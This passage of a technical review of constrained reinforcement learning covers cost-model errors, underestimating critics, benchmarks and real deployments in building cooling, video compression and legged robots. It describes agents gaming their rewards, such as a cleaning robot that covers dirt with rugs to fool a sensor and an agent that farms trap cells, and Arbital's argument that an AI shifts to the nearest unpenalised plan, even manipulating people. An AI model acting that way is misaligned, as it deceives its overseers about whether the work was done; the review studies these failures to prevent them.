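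The bound requires the average error under the new policy, but builders usually measure the error on records from older policies. The courier's cost model in the third row is right about 990 slow trips and wrong by 1 about 10 fast ones, so its average error on the records is 0.01. Since a trip is a single step, using that average in the bound would put the true cost within 0.01 of the prediction. But the trained robot always takes the fast route, where the error is 1.

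The error under a new policy can be as large as the error on the records multiplied by the largest ratio $\rho_\pi(s,a)/\rho_D(s,a)$, where $\rho_D$ is the occupancy measure of the records. For the courier, that ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. If an action never appears in the records, the average error on them gives no information about the error on that action. Training makes large ratios likely because it favours actions whose cost the model underestimates.

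Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, measured this kind of gap. Their agents work in teams and train mostly on episodes that a world model imagines. The paper proves a version of the bound with a second term for errors in predicting what happens next. For imagined episodes of 14 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, the gap between real and imagined cost is at most

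$$13.1\,\varepsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the average cost error, $\varepsilon_P$ the average error in the predicted next state and $c_{\max}$ the largest possible cost per step. On a simulated running robot, the cost predictor was off by at most about 0.004 per step on stored data, which contributes only 0.05. The other term is useless in practice. Once $\varepsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, the bound is larger than any gap that could occur, and the researchers couldn't show that their $\varepsilon_P$ was smaller than that.

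The world model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs, and in the two settings described in detail it underestimated the real cost by about a third. The cost predictor itself accounted for little of this error. The world model seems to have been wrong mainly about where the agents would end up, so checking the cost predictor on recorded states wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Their remedy is to train the agents on imagined cost but adjust the multiplier using the cost of real episodes. This corrects for any error that scales all costs by the same factor. If the courier's cost model assigned 0.4 to each fast trip but the company counted real near-misses accurately, the multiplier would climb to 15 and hold the robot at 30% fast trips. In a simulated battle with a limit of zero lost units, agents lost 2.05 units per battle when the multiplier was based on measured cost and 2.49 when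 it was based on imagined cost. They won 95% of battles either way. The difference in losses is a weak result because each version had only three runs, with a spread of about 0.4. Neither version met the limit.

The remedy fails when the cost model does not capture a harm. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the multiplier grows forever while the policy stays unsafe, and the third row of the courier example shows the same failure. If the model assigns a cost of 0 to every route, the fast route scores $10 - \lambda \times 0 = 10$ for any $\lambda$. Accurate counts keep raising the multiplier, but the robot never changes its route. A multiplier that passes its theoretical bound can therefore also be a sign of a fault in the cost model.

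### Critics that guess too low

An agent can underestimate its costs even when the cost function is right, because it trains on a critic's estimates of future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) attributes many violations during training to this underestimation.

The bias comes from minimising a noisy estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal chance. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the average is just above 8. An agent that is over its limit picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, so it keeps choosing actions whose cost it underestimates.

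A cost critic's underestimates feed into its estimates for earlier states. At $\gamma=0.99$, a bias of 0.1 per update can accumulate to about 10. Reward critics overestimate reward, and both errors make risky, high-reward actions look better than they are.

Gao and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes for Constrained Policy Optimization and for the PID version of the multiplier method. In several environments, both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost by a wide margin.

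MICE stores unsafe states the agent has visited and gives each new state an extra cost that grows with its similarity to the ten nearest stored states. The weight on this extra cost rises while the critic underestimates the measured costs and falls while it overestimates them. On four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with six runs each and a cost limit of 25, MICE had fewer violations than earlier methods and similar or better returns. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's bias also moved close to zero, which supports the explanation that underestimated costs lead to violations.

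They also tested a fixed safety margin, replacing the memory with a constant addition of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate. Returns fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A constant raises the estimate equally for dangerous and harmless states, so the agent can't learn from it which ones to avoid.

MICE assumes that the environment reports each cost without error, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy. They suggest storing a state when its expected future cost is high, so that a single bad reading matters less. That would help with random errors, but not with the courier's sensor, which fails to detect near-misses on the same street every day.

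### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studied an agent that exploits a poor reward in a small environment, then used a cost to stop the exploitation. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, up to a maximum of 24. The true goal is the number of units that reach the bin.

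Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered the dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true goal, while the one that always used the bin scored 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true goal. The proxy therefore hardly distinguishes cleaning up the dirt from covering it.

Osei then trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a cost of 1 for each patch it covered and 1 for carrying undelivered dirt at the end. The second agent's reward fell by 2 for each unit of cost.

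| Agent | Proxy score | Units delivered, out of 4 | Patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with the cost | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Each unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. The sensor credits the robot with 1 in every case. Delivery adds 1 to the true goal, and each of the other two outcomes adds 1 to the cost. In every episode, then,

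$$\text{proxy gain}=\text{true gain}+\text{cost}.$$

If a rule stopped the robot from ever exceeding a cost of $K$ in an episode, the true gain would always be at least the proxy gain minus $K$. Osei proves this but doesn't train such an agent. Even $K=0$ wouldn't get the robot to clean, because a robot that touches nothing also has a cost of 0.

The reported numbers have two discrepancies. The penalised agent's cost was 1. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with dirt on board, but the discussion says it abandoned none. Both agents also finished on 23, apparently from the same starting grid, yet their gains are given as 2 and 3, so one total is probably off by one. The identity still follows from the rules of the game.

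The evidence is limited in other ways. Both agents trained on a single layout, and the penalty was fixed rather than adjusted to meet a limit. The second agent also had more training (800 episodes instead of 500) and 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, later experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent began returning to its old behaviour. The penalty made honest cleaning the better choice, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn it.

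A larger concern is that Osei knew both exploits when writing the cost. Anyone able to write this cost could have written the true goal directly and more briefly. By the identity, the proxy minus the cost is the true reward, so an agent with a penalty of 1 would have trained on exactly the true reward. Osei's agent, with a penalty of 2, trained on the true reward minus the cost, although Osei stresses that it never saw the true reward.

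### Do costs escape the problem of specifying rewards?

A reward function rarely captures everything its designer wants, and OpenAI's 2019 argument for separate cost functions started from this problem. Whether a cost function is easier to get right depends on what it must prohibit.

Prohibitions are sometimes, but not always, simpler to specify than goals. A contact sensor can detect that a robot has hit someone, whereas it is hard to specify what makes a delivery considerate. But the cleaning robot's goal took one term and its prohibitions two. A prohibition may also seem simple only because people already understand the concept. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, points out that "poisonous" is one word for us, while the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated.

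Costs may also transfer between tasks, as Anwar and colleagues' learned constraints did. But a cost that fits an expert's behaviour perfectly can still fail when the available options change, as the courier's did when the fast route closed. Reuse is safest when the new agent faces the choices the cost was tested on.

A cost is easier to test than a whole reward. The company can stage near-misses on each street and count how many the sensor records, without training a robot. Gao and colleagues found errors by comparing estimated costs with measured ones, as did Shmueli and Shperberg. This works only if the builder has a better measurement to compare against.

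The best argument for cost constraints is that they limit damage even when the reward is wrong, as the courier's limit would have done after the pay rise. If a faulty sensor records each near-miss with probability at least $q$, the true cost can exceed $d$ but is at most $d/q$, which is 0.75 for the courier. The constraint places no limit on harms that the cost function doesn't count.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

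Arbital's article argues that prohibitions keep failing as an agent finds more options. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts planning to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise known drugs, and it looks for a new one. They penalise the AI for drugging people, and it decides to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. Each penalty rules out the last plan, but the best remaining plan is usually similar.

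The same thing can happen to the courier on a small scale. The company notices the flower beds and adds a cost for entering the park. If the robot can also use a cycle path that earns 8.8, and near-misses with cyclists add no cost, it will take that path next.

The argument applies only when the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the options are too numerous to list, and the designer lacks a complete definition of what is good. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square leaves no unforeseen equivalent because the designer can check every square. The same is true of the original courier, which has only three routes. The argument therefore matters more when a system has more options and searches them better.

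In the comments, one reader agrees with the reasoning but doubts that anyone would build a system that maximises something subject to a few ad hoc exclusions, since the approach looks hopeless. But constrained reinforcement learning with a handwritten cost has roughly this form. The doubt is more reasonable for very capable systems, whose builders may well choose another design, than for the agents people train today.

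There is little direct evidence. Arbital cites people who respond to a new law by doing the nearest legal thing. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which found a similar strategy several times after the rules of a naval wargame changed. The post considers whether an AI could infer the general rule from enough example patches, including restrictions very unlike the examples. It leaves the question open and warns that the AI might learn to manipulate the people giving the examples. Cost models trained on human judgments attempt this kind of generalisation, but so far they are least reliable in situations their training examples don't cover.

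Arbital favours having the agent choose from approved strategies rather than from everything that nobody has banned. For the courier, that means a list of permitted streets. The list excludes the park and the cycle path, but also any new safe street until someone approves it. Offline methods that stay near recorded behaviour involve a similar trade-off.

### Reward hacking inside the limit

Even with a perfect cost function, the agent can exploit the reward in ways that incur no cost. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested this on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and each visit to one of three trap cells gave 4, although the designer did not want the agent to visit them.

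| Method | Trap visits in the last 100 episodes | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 4,290 | 166 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 4,301 | 166 |
| Singha's method | 274 | 1.2 |

The constrained agent visited a trap about 43 times per episode, as often as the agent without constraints. This is expected if the cost doesn't cover the traps. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the algorithm enforces a cost, but it illustrates that limiting one harm doesn't correct a mistaken reward.

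Singha's method reduces the score of an action when several critics disagree about its value or when simulated judges disagree about its reward. It avoided most of the traps, but since the goal was worth 10, its mean reward of 1.2 suggests that it seldom reached the goal.

### Margins, pessimism and audits

A builder who expects the cost function to be wrong can tighten the limit. If the courier's sensor catches at least 40% of near-misses, a limit of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the reported cost keeps the true cost within 0.3. If the sensor actually catches every near-miss, the robot takes the fast route on only 12% of trips, and its reward is 4.72 instead of 5.8. To set the limit, the builder has to know the sensor's lowest catch rate on any street. A tighter limit also doesn't protect against harm that the cost function leaves out, such as damage to flower beds.

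Another approach is to learn a cost function that errs on the side of caution. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), judges label a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The learned cost of an action is 1 if more than half of its appearances were in unsafe stretches, and 0 otherwise. A truly unsafe action appears only in unsafe stretches, so it gets a cost of 1. A policy that is safe under the learned cost is therefore also safe under the true one. This guarantee assumes correct labels and doesn't cover actions missing from the labelled data.

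The errors are all harmless actions marked as unsafe, and there can be many of them. Suppose the courier takes the fast route on 30% of trips and the slow route on the rest. If judges label pairs of trips, a slow trip is in a safe pair 70% of the time, so the slow route gets a cost of 0. If they label groups of three, a slow trip is in a safe group only 49% of the time, so the slow route gets a cost of 1 and the robot has no acceptable route left. This may explain why the method, tested under the name RLSF by Li and colleagues, was so overcautious.

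Pessimism also depends on identifying where the cost model is uncertain. Disagreement between several cost models can reveal where data is sparse. But if a sensor fails to record 60% of near-misses on every trip, the data will be plentiful and consistent, and the models will give similar, wrong estimates.

Independent measurement can reveal the fault in that case. Suppose an observer follows the robot on 20 trips after training. If 75% of the trips are fast, the observer should see about 15 near-misses, compared with about 6 for a robot at the limit. The chance of then seeing 6 or fewer is about 3 in 100,000, so a single day of observation would expose the fault. More data from the same sensor wouldn't help, because after 10,000 trips the company would have an estimate of 0.3 with a margin of error of 0.01.

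Language model developers face the same difficulty when the cost model that guided training is also used to evaluate the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* scores the harmfulness of test answers with the researchers' own cost model. Its confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the cost model. Pandit and colleagues document such errors in Safe RLHF's cost model, listing answers on which it disagreed sharply with expert judgment.

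An audit should examine how the trained policy behaves and look for harms beyond those in the cost function. An observer who counts only near-misses will also overlook harm to the flower beds, so the company should ask observers to report anything that looks wrong, and ask the people who live along the route as well.

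## Testing a constrained agent and putting it to work

Watching a robot on the street where it operates shows whether that robot is safe enough there. Researchers compare training methods on shared simulated tasks to find out whether a method is likely to work elsewhere. The cost function in these tasks is correct by definition because it is part of the simulator, but a real system's cost function may be wrong.

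### The Safety Gym protocol

Before Safety Gym, researchers tested constrained methods on different tasks and often compared them by looking for the cost curve with the fewest spikes. Ray and colleagues proposed reporting the final policy's return and cost for every training run, along with the cost rate described earlier. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and their cost limit is 25 per episode, so a training run that averages 25 has a cost rate of 0.025.

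Suppose an agent takes 100 unsafe steps per episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second. It finishes training within the limit, but its cost rate over the whole run is 0.06, more than twice the allowed level.

One set of ranking rules places every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that breaks it, however much reward each earns. Between two agents that meet the limit, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure.

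A 2019 study tested five algorithms on 18 tasks, in which three kinds of simulated robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Each algorithm had three training runs per task. The table gives average results relative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores costs.

| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
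| TRPO, which also ignores costs | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with an adjustable multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with an adjustable multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If PPO took 100 unsafe steps in an episode, 75 over the limit, CPO's figure would mean about 69 unsafe steps. The multiplier methods nearly met the limit but earned at most a third of PPO's return. On the four-legged robot, the multiplier methods earned almost nothing, while CPO earned about half of PPO's return and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

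This contradicted Achiam and colleagues' finding that CPO stayed close to the limit while a multiplier method overshot it. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used as a safety margin, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any algorithm at its best. The ranking didn't hold in Tetteh and Fleming's later tests on one of the navigation tasks, where CPO was the only one of five methods to meet the limit, though it earned little reward.

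### Newer test suites

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with speed-limit and multi-agent tasks. OmniSafe is a library that combines such environments with ready-made algorithms. Researchers still use such tasks much as they did in 2019. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five training runs each.

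Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of test onto graphics processors, which simulate thousands of copies of a task in parallel. Their simulator ran 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium at its best. They finished hundreds of training runs in two weeks on a single processor, and estimate that the same runs would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They also made most of the tasks harder, so scores from the two suites aren't comparable.

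The experiments covered PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and a limit of 25. A method won a setting if it earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit.

| Method | Settings won, out of 24 | Share of settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with an adjustable multiplier | 2 | 96% |
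| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with Sauté RL's remaining allowance | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |

The ordinary multiplier method was again the safest and again earned little reward. P3O performed best in the most settings but exceeded the limit in 7 of the 24.

P3O looks worse if violations during training matter. For the four strongest methods, Tomilin and colleagues averaged the excess over the limit across all of training and divided it by the limit. The agent in the earlier example, with 100 unsafe steps per episode and then 20, would score 1.5. P3O had the highest, and therefore worst, score on seven of the eight easiest settings. On a task where a humanoid robot had to keep below a speed limit, P3O scored above 1, although its final policy was safe.

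The tasks were much harder when agents had to learn from small camera images instead of sensor readings. No method, not even PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, agents earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit.

### How a passing score can mislead

Training involves chance, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events. Suppose five runs of a method produce policies with costs of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 45. The average is 24, so the method meets a limit of 25 on average. But two of the five policies exceed the limit, by 15 and 20, and a builder who trains only once might get a policy that does too.

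The average is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 46 from these five runs. The excess that Ray and colleagues report avoids part of the problem, because they compute it for each run and count runs below the limit as 0 before averaging. For these five runs, the average excess is 7.

To measure how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the eight easiest settings. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and on the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% after 20 runs. For an average cost of 24, an interval of ±30% spans about 17 to 31. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results by chance, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20.

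A limit can also be too loose to test whether a method controls cost. On two of the easiest settings, PPO ended within the limit even though it ignores cost, so passing there shows only that a safe method can earn reward.

General training settings can matter more than the choice of safety method. PPO has a setting that limits how much each update can change the policy. On a box-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS, the previous leader. A comparison in which only the new method is well tuned is therefore weak evidence about the method itself.

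Most papers report results at only one limit, so they don't show how reward changes with the limit. For example, one method might train the courier to mix slow and fast trips but always stay 0.1 near-misses below its limit, while another might use the whole limit but mix only slow and side trips. Comparing them at one limit wouldn't show whether the same method earns more reward at other limits.

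| Limit on near-misses per trip | Reward, slow and fast with a margin | Reward, slow and side without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 6 |

The two methods look equally good at the usual limit of 0.3, but the second is better at a stricter limit and the first is better at a looser one. Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for the ordinary multiplier method and found that it adapted on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

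### What a clean record proves

When a paper reports no violations at all, the number of trials determines what that means. If each trial independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% when

$$p>\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

so $n$ clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about $3/n$. After 100 trips without a near-miss, the courier's true rate could still be 3%. To support a claim of at most one violation in 10,000 trips, the company needs about 30,000 clean ones. If it sees a single near-miss, it needs about 47,000 trips in total.

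At ten trips a day, one robot would take more than eight years to make 30,000 trips. The fastest tasks in the suite by Tomilin and colleagues simulate about a million steps a second, so 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take roughly half a minute, but the result holds only for the simulator. The trials also have to use the same policy. If ten policies each complete 128 episodes without a failure, that doesn't show that a particular one of them fails in fewer than 2% of episodes.

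The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, which a thousand trips on quiet Sundays would not.

### Checking a paper's safety claim

A method can be safer than the alternatives and still exceed the limit. Hazra and colleagues report that their method adhered to the constraints better than the baselines on two kinds of Safety-Gymnasium task, but that its policies still violated them frequently. A paper can also set a strict limit and then judge its results by a looser standard. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 on some of Safety-Gymnasium's hardest tasks and reports the probability of a safe episode, which is the right measure for that limit. But its results table marks a method as unsafe only if that probability is below 50%.

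A reader can check a claim with these questions:

1. Does the result describe one policy that someone could deploy, or an average over several?
2. Does the paper give the cost of every training run, and are there at least five?
3. Would an agent that ignores cost have broken the limit?
4. How often did the agent break the limit during training?
5. How bad were the worst episodes?
6. Does the method still do well at a stricter and a looser limit?
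7. Did the researchers tune the competing methods as carefully as their own?
8. How many test episodes did they run, and what violation rate can that number rule out?
9. Did a filter or fallback correct the agent during the test, and will it be there in use?
10. Is the cost in the test an independent measure of harm, or the same model the agent trained on?

Few papers answer all ten questions. The first three and the eighth are usually the easiest to check, and failing any one of them weakens the paper's claim.

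### Cooling commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented live trials. DeepMind, Google and the building management company Trane Technologies let an agent control the plants that chill water for two sites, one a university campus and the other a mix of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

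The reward was the negative of the energy used. The agent had 59 limits on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 limits on sensor readings such as temperatures, where small violations were acceptable. The engineers had considered penalties for breaking the sensor limits but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

Every five minutes the agent did the following:

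1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on actions.
2. Several neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would reach.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted reading broke a limit after adding a margin for disagreement between the networks.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar margin, and sometimes tried a less certain one to learn from it.

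The building's own control system then checked the settings and could change them. If no action was safe, control went back to the existing rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

At each site, the agent and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the other site. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, so they might be lower over a full year in a hot climate. But the engineers had improved the rule-based controller before the test, so an average plant might save more.

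The agent met the sensor limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based controller, whose violations showed that some limits were too tight. The agent made about 13,000 decisions at each site over about 45 days of control. Even if it had never broken a limit, this would only have shown a violation rate below about one in 4,000, and the evidence would be weaker still because successive readings are far from independent.

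Much of the work went into the limits. Sometimes several limits conflicted and left the agent with no action to choose. At other times the old controller did things that the agent was not allowed to do. The engineers and Trane relaxed the limits in both cases. Nobody had needed to write these rules down so precisely before, and the managers found it much easier to judge a particular situation than to list every rule in advance.

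The old rule-based controller nearly always chose the same settings, so a network trained on its records could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings, a problem that offline methods also face. The average prediction error would not have revealed this, so the engineers tested whether the model's predictions changed in the right direction when one setting changed, for example when a second chiller came on. Two chillers use more energy than one at about 200 tons of cooling load, but less at 800 tons. The engineers eventually trained only on records from the agent's own control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

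*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still uses these trials as its main case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes them as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". It doesn't count the earlier cooling system in Google's data centres, because no public primary source establishes that a reinforcement learning controller ran it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does count that system. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, and theirs also works mainly by predicting the near future and searching for a good action.

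### Compressing video

A video encoder decides how much detail to keep in each frame. More detail means better quality but a larger file. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's MuZero algorithm to make this decision. The reward was the quality of the finished video, and the limit was the bitrate (data per second) that the user asked for.

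They first tried an adjustable multiplier, which was hard to tune and gave poor results. One multiplier can't suit every video, because an extra bit improves quality more in some videos than in others. The courier has the same problem if it has separate limits for days when the fast route is open and days when it is closed, because it needs a multiplier of 6 on open days and 4 on closed days. With 20,000 training videos and five target bitrates, the video agent would have needed up to 100,000 multipliers.

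Instead of using a multiplier, the system scores the agent against its own past attempts. For each video and target, it keeps running averages of the quality and of the overshoot, the amount by which the bitrate exceeds the target. A new attempt scores +1 if it beats the average and −1 if it does worse. If either the attempt or the average is over the target, only the overshoot counts. If both are within it, only quality counts. This resembles a strict priority order in which the bitrate limit comes before quality. The drawback is that the agent has to encode every video several times at each target before the averages are useful.

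The final policy was tested on 3,062 five-second video clips at nine target bitrates against the standard controller of libvpx, a widely used video encoder. The second version of the agent was also rewarded for saving bits when it couldn't improve quality.

| Controller | Data saved at equal quality | Videos over the target | Videos over by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64% | 6.1% |
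| MuZero | 4.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| MuZero, second version | 6.3% | 16.1% | 2.3% |

Only the learned policy enforced the limit, and it broke the limit on about one video in six. That is acceptable here because a slightly larger file harms nobody. The policy was tested in the form the researchers would use, choosing the most probable setting for each frame without MuZero's usual search, which takes too long. This was the right test because switching from random to most-probable choices can change how often a policy breaks its limit, as in the courier example.

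The table's results come from an offline test, not live traffic. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the work was "one tiny step into the real world". The Decoder reported that YouTube was using the system on a portion of its videos, with an average saving of 4%. Google DeepMind (2023) gave the same figure and said it had extended the approach to how the encoder groups frames.

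### Walking robots

Engineers who train a walking robot usually combine many reward terms, for speed, balance, smooth motion and low motor effort, and spend a lot of time tuning their weights. Kim, Oh and colleagues (*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, 2023) turned many of these terms into constraints. They trained controllers for several legged robots, tested them over difficult terrain in simulation and on real machines, and had to tune only one reward coefficient. They claim that this reduces engineering work, as we would expect from the argument for using limits instead of penalties.

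*CaT* (2024) adapts the idea of ending a training episode when the robot breaks a constraint by making the chance of ending grow with the size of the violation. Ending the episode on every violation failed completely, because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and never gets far enough to learn.

Ending only some episodes keeps learning possible, but the probability of ending one acts as a penalty weight. Suppose a near-miss ends the courier's day of ten trips with a probability of 10%. The robot's best plan is to take the slow route on the first trip, when it has the most remaining trips to lose, and the fast route on every later one. A designer who wants 0.3 near-misses per trip would have to find the right probability by trial and error.

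The resulting controller ran on a real four-legged robot, which climbed stairs forwards and sideways, walked up a slope and got onto a platform as high as its own body. For each obstacle, *CaT* reports the success rate and the share of time in which any joint exceeded its torque limit. Measuring violations on the physical robot is good practice, since a policy that respects a limit in simulation may exceed it on real motors. The demonstrations took place on an obstacle course and did not cover months of service.

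### What the benchmarks leave out

The table compares the usual benchmark with the three real systems.

| | Benchmarks | Cooling | Video | Walking robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of limits | Usually one | 83 | One per video | Several |
| What a limit covers | Average total cost of an episode | Each action, and sensor readings over a short horizon | Bitrate of each finished video | Mainly physical quantities such as torque |
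| Where the agent learns | Simulator | The building itself | A real encoder, on stored videos | Simulator |
| What enforces the limits in use | Learned policy | Filter, building checks and fallback controller | Learned policy | Learned policy |

Only the cooling system had hard limits, and fixed rules enforced them. In the other two, the developers relied on the learned policy, and occasional violations did little damage.

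The methods also differ from those that benchmarks usually rank. The cooling system filtered actions, the video system dropped its multiplier, and *CaT* ended episodes early. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a real test that used an adjustable multiplier, but its experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours. Benchmark comparisons of multiplier rules may therefore matter less in practice than one would expect from the number of papers about them, although companies don't publish everything they deploy.

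*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests safety filters on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. It reports far fewer violations during training, sometimes none, and task performance that matched or exceeded that of constrained methods. It also proves that a filter does not reduce long-run performance if it is permissive enough. Such a filter is easier to build when the simulator's rules are known.

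The amount of data differs even more. The cooling agent collected about 300 records a day. At that rate, the 500 million steps that Tomilin and colleagues allowed each run would take more than 4,500 years. Equipment and sensors also changed during the trials. When someone recalibrated a drifting thermometer, its readings jumped, and so did the constrained quantity.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) criticises existing suites for leaving out the complexity of industry, and offers planning and scheduling problems from operations research with explicit costs. These tasks are more realistic, but the suite still supplies the cost function. Engineers at the cooling sites spent much of their time finding out which limits were wrong, and an agent can score well on any of these suites without anyone doing that work.
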